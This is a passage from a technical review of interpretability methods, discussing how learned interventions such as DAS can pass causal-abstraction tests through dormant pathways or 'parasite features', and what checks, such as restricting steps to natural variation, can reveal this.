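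Another version of the penalty covers only the directions that DAS swaps. On a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes, DAS trained with this penalty alone produced a divergence of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was above 99% for both. The penalised version also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

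The penalty lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't rule one out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It also pulls activations towards an average, which can be a poor target. In their four-number example, the average for class A would be the point that the network doesn't classify as A.

### Parasite features

An edit can mislead even without producing unusual activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, the verb is singular after "The man next to the counter" and plural after "The woman next to the counter". A language model represents the subject's gender, and it also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A learned swap can link the two, so that replacing the gender changes the verb.

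If d is the direction that discriminates between genders, s is the direction that steers the verb, and the two are perpendicular, the combined edit is

h̃ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)(d + λs).

The intervention multiplies the difference in gender along d by λ and moves the representation by that amount along the verb direction s. Suppose men are at −1 and women at 1 along d, all the sentences are at −3 along s because their subjects are singular, and the model predicts a plural verb above 0. With λ = 2, swapping a woman into a sentence about a man moves it from −3 to 1 along s, and the model predicts "are". Swapping in another man leaves the sentence at −3 because the gender difference is 0.

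Ordinary DAS only rotates the coordinates, so it must measure and move along the same vector. With DAS, a difference in gender alone can shift the representation along s by at most half that difference, here from −3 to −2, which leaves the verb singular. A general invertible linear map doesn't have this limit. Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map will pass the causal abstraction test whenever a discriminating and a steering direction exist, aren't parallel, and separate the inputs and outputs cleanly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

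The experiments added a small linear map to DAS, acting on two of the rotated coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, this version controlled the verb through the subject's gender much more consistently than rotation alone. The effect also appeared in Qwen2-1.5B, where at the best layer the swap typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the added map, compared with 8 for rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, rotation alone did equally well, possibly because it also found parasite features.

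The addition task is more worrying because a researcher might well believe the hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and the carry is a plausible intermediate step. Sutter and colleagues could not find a direction for it with rotation, but they could with the extended method, and swapping the supposed carry changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm requires. They then trained the same method to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead, and it succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every number. No sensible method of addition uses a carry in those nine ways, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry.

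Removing the two dimensions that the method found for the carry lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13 points). The model can add almost perfectly without the two dimensions, though removing them lowers accuracy slightly more than removing random pairs. Sutter and colleagues note that language models sometimes compensate for removed components, so this doesn't prove that the model normally leaves the dimensions unused.

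They also mapped the model's output across the two-dimensional plane that each method had learned. For genuine subject-verb agreement, sentences lay in the region where the model predicts a verb that matches their subject in number. For the parasite features, the inputs separated along one diagonal of the plane and the outputs changed along the other.

Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' mixture as a special case. A parasite's discriminating direction need not be in the null space, and its steering direction need not be dormant. For example, the verb direction is active in every sentence with a plural subject. The edited activation may therefore resemble a real activation from a different kind of input, so a check for off-distribution activations could miss it.

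### Which of these problems affect class directions?

Adding a fixed vector avoids part of the problem because the edit doesn't depend on a measurement of the activation. In h + αv, the experimenter chooses the step, so a component of v that carries information but has no effect contributes nothing to the flip. The constructions by Makelov and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues both require an edit whose size depends on the activation. Among the edits used on class and concept directions, the colour swap by Savietto and colleagues has this dependence, because it measures the activation along one colour's vector and moves it along the difference between two.

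For the same reason, the null-space test is uninformative for a fixed vector at the last layer. Deleting the vector's null-space part leaves every logit unchanged, so every vector passes.

The difference of means also has no component along any direction in which the two class means coincide, so at the last layer it can't activate a dormant direction. A full step raises the logit margin by (w_t − w_s)·(μ_t − μ_s), which equals the average difference in margin between real malamute and husky photographs. If the small network's two classes were x = 1 and x = 5, the difference of means would be (4, 0, 4). Adding it would leave the dormant value at zero and change the output through the third value, as in ordinary runs.

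A step along the difference of head weights can change a prediction through activation values that never vary in real data. If the miniature classifier had a third activation value that was zero for every real photograph but had a weight of 5 in the malamute score, the difference of head weights would be (2, −1.5, 5). A step along it would add 31.25 to the margin per unit of α, with 25 of that coming from the third value. The shortest route to the boundary would therefore get 80% of its effect from a weight that has never influenced a real prediction. Weight decay should shrink such weights in a trained network, but an experimenter can check by keeping only the part of the step that lies along directions in which real activations vary and recomputing the change in margin. In this example, 20% of the change would remain, whereas a step along the difference of means would keep its full effect.

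This check also detects a fixed vector that mixes the two kinds of component. Activations in the small network separate clearly along (1, 1, 0)/√2 because the first value, the decoding component, differs between inputs. A fixed step along the same vector changes the output because the second value, the steering component, has a weight of 2. In ordinary runs, the network relies on the third value, which is not part of this vector. An experimenter who tests only separation and effect would get two positive results and might wrongly conclude that the network relies on this direction. When the step is restricted to natural variation, only a quarter of its effect remains.

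This kind of mixture could arise when a vector is trained both to detect a class and to change the output, as ReFT-r1 vectors are for concepts in language models. This possibility is a reason to test such vectors more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are mixtures. Vectors computed by averaging activations aren't trained for these two goals.

The guarantee for the difference of means does not hold at earlier layers. In Grant and colleagues' four-number example, which uses this direction, the shift can switch on a nonlinear unit that is inactive for both classes. They suggest recording which ReLU units the edited activations switch on. For a step from husky to malamute, a unit that is active after the edit but never for real malamutes would be a warning sign.

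Parasite features are less of a threat to a direction between two classes than to a direction for some other concept, because real malamute photographs do receive the label "malamute", whereas sentences about one woman don't lead to plural verbs. But a learned swap that measures snow and moves the activation along the breed margin could change the prediction from husky to malamute whenever it replaces a snowy background, even if snow has no effect on the head's output. Restricting the step to natural variation wouldn't reveal this, because both snow and breed vary naturally. Removing the snow from the photograph itself would reveal it, because the label wouldn't change.

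The null space can also mislead researchers when they render a shifted activation as an image. If the head ignores snow but huskies appear in snow more often than malamutes do, a step along the difference of means from husky to malamute still removes some snow. A decoder may then show the snow disappearing as the label changes, although its removal did not contribute to the change. Removing the null-space part of the step leaves its effect on the logits the same, so decoding the activation after this reduced step would help show which visible changes affect the prediction, provided the decoder still works on that activation.

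### How much does the route matter?

Defenders of interventions don't claim that every successful edit reveals a mechanism. Wu and colleagues want high interchange accuracy on held-out examples, and they consider the unexpected directions discoveries about how networks represent information. Grant and colleagues think that large and varied sets of test interventions are enough for many practical projects, though not for a complete account of a network's mechanisms. The parasite results complicate both answers, because those swaps also succeeded on held-out examples. A comparison with effects that the hypothesis doesn't predict, such as a carry that changes the answer by 3, exposed the problem.

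Makelov and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from editing it. An edit is meant to change the model, so they don't consider its use of a dormant pathway a sign that something is wrong. They connect this to earlier work by Hase and colleagues, who found that one can overwrite a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layers.

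The same distinction applies to class directions. An edit that makes a classifier forget a class, like Kim and Do's, can succeed no matter which mechanism causes the forgetting. Someone who only wants to predict the effect of a given step can measure it on a representative set of photographs.

If conditions can change, controlling a prediction still requires some knowledge of how the edit affects it. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to their example, with a score that also depends on a context value. Unit 3 raises that score in the edited activation, so the prediction switches from A to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas no natural activation in the example leads to C until the value exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested the edit only at context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.
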